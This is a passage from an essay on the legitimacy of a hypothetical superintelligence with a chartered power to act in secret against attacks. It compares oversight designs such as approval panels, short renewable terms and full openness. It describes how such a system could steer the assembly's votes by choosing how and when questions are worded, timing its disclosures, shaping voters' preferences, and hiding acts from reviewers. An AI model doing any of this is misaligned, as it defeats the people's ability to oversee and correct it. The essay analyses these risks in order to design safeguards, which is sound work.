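Publishing the full records would settle which plots the system stopped, but that might not happen for five years. By then the minister may have won another election, and the police may have spent years teaching methods that never worked. The system could publish separate totals for different kinds of attack, and tell police chiefs in confidence which successes were their own. This would help the police learn, but slightly increase the risk of leaks.

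Lazar compares two people who make the same successful choices, one because of a horoscope and the other because she understands why they are right. He thinks the first has less control over her own life. A country whose citizens don't know why they are safe has a similar problem. Some people might be content with this, and most would put up with it to avoid being killed.

### A vote whose result the system can foresee

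A vote can still be meaningful if a superintelligence can predict its result. A friend may know that you will lend her your car, but she still has to ask. Prediction becomes a problem when the superintelligence can also choose how and when to ask voters.

Suppose there are 200 fair ways to word and time a vote on the charter, and the assembly would say yes to ten of them. Someone who chose among them at random would get a yes 5% of the time. A system that could predict every result would choose one of the ten and get a yes every time. It would do this without lying to anyone, and the assembly would have had no real opportunity to refuse.

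People can remove much of this advantage by writing the ballot question themselves and setting the date of the vote years ahead. They can also fix the dates on which the system publishes its records, so that it can't release news of a rescue before the vote and news of a mistake afterwards. Ideally, they would hold the first vote before the system was capable enough to steer it.

These rules don't cover the system's open actions. If the system discovers a cure for a disease in March, publishing it may win the system the vote in June. The system should still publish the cure immediately, since people would die while it waited, and voters are entitled to judge it by its achievements. But it shouldn't choose which disease to work on by asking which cure would win the most votes. The charter forbids only secret action to influence decisions about the system, so the charter would need another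 rule against choosing open actions for that purpose.

Slower influence is harder to deal with. Bales cites the political theorist Steven Lukes for the idea that shaping what people believe and want is one way to exercise power over them. After thirty years with the system, voters may approve of the zone because they can no longer imagine managing without it. Mill similarly feared a people whose minds are "formed by, and consenting to" the loss of their own powers. Schools and newspapers shape voters too, so influence alone can't invalidate a vote. Influence is more worrying if the same agent shapes the voters, benefits from the result and knows it in advance.

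The assembly's approval is more convincing as a real choice if the assembly has sometimes said no, for example by narrowing the zone, rejecting an extension or letting the power lapse for a year. Thirty years of unanimous renewals would be hard to interpret, because they could mean that the system has done an excellent job or that nobody can refuse it any more.

### Four rival designs

The charter has several competitors, and the virus plot shows some of the differences.

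| Design | The virus plot | What people control | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full openness | The plotter by the freezer releases the virus | They can challenge any act as soon as it begins | Some attacks succeed that secret action would have stopped |
| Human approval of each secret act | The system stops it if a panel agrees by Friday | A panel can refuse each act | Delay, leaks and a panel that may approve everything |
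| A short renewable zone | The system stops it | The assembly votes often on the power, but not on single acts | Votes come before most of the evidence |
| No zone and no intervention | It goes ahead unless the police discover it | People rely entirely on their own institutions | Deaths that the system could have prevented |

Full openness protects people better than this example suggests. The system could openly develop vaccines, improve air filters and teach the police to detect dangerous laboratories. Openness would fail only against attacks that these measures missed and secrecy could have stopped. If such attacks are rare, openness is the better choice, because it also avoids the problem of attribution and lets people object at once.

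Requiring human approval fixes the charter's most serious defect, since the panel could hold back a plan. With only twelve acts a year, its members would have time to study each case. They would rely heavily on the system's evidence, though, and might get into the habit of agreeing. Appointing someone to argue against every plan would help. The panel couldn't consider an attack that was minutes away, but it could approve narrow responses in advance, such as disabling a detonator.

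Limiting how long the zone lasts limits the damage from a bad decision. The Roman limit of six months would give the assembly many more chances to refuse renewal than the charter's three years. But if records can stay sealed for five years, the assembly might have to vote ten times before it saw all the records from the first six months. Short terms therefore need faster disclosure. Otherwise the assembly votes more often without knowing much more, and patient plotters may wait for the power to lapse.

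If there is no zone and the system never intervenes, responsibility stays entirely with people. The police would have to maintain their own skills, and everyone would know who deserved the credit. A society could legitimately choose this if it understood that people would die whom the system could have saved, but their families might reasonably ask why nobody let it help. This arrangement also wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, because the system could still start interfering.

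For a power that the system uses about once a month, combining human approval with short terms looks better than the charter alone. The case for allowing any secret power, rather than keeping full openness, then depends on how many lives the power would save. People would have to estimate that number without relying only on the system that would hold the power.

The argument for any declared zone becomes much weaker if people can't tell whether the system is keeping its limits. A system that carried out twelve secret acts and one that carried out 200 could publish the same total in January, and reviewers would see only the records the system chose to archive. Citizens couldn't determine that it was using its power legitimately, so it would fail Lazar's test even if it was honest. The assembly couldn't sensibly decide whether to renew the power, and a panel could refuse only the acts the system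 told it about. The declaration might also make abuse harder to detect, because a single hidden act proves that the system has broken the rules under full openness, but under a declared zone it could be one of the twelve the charter allows.
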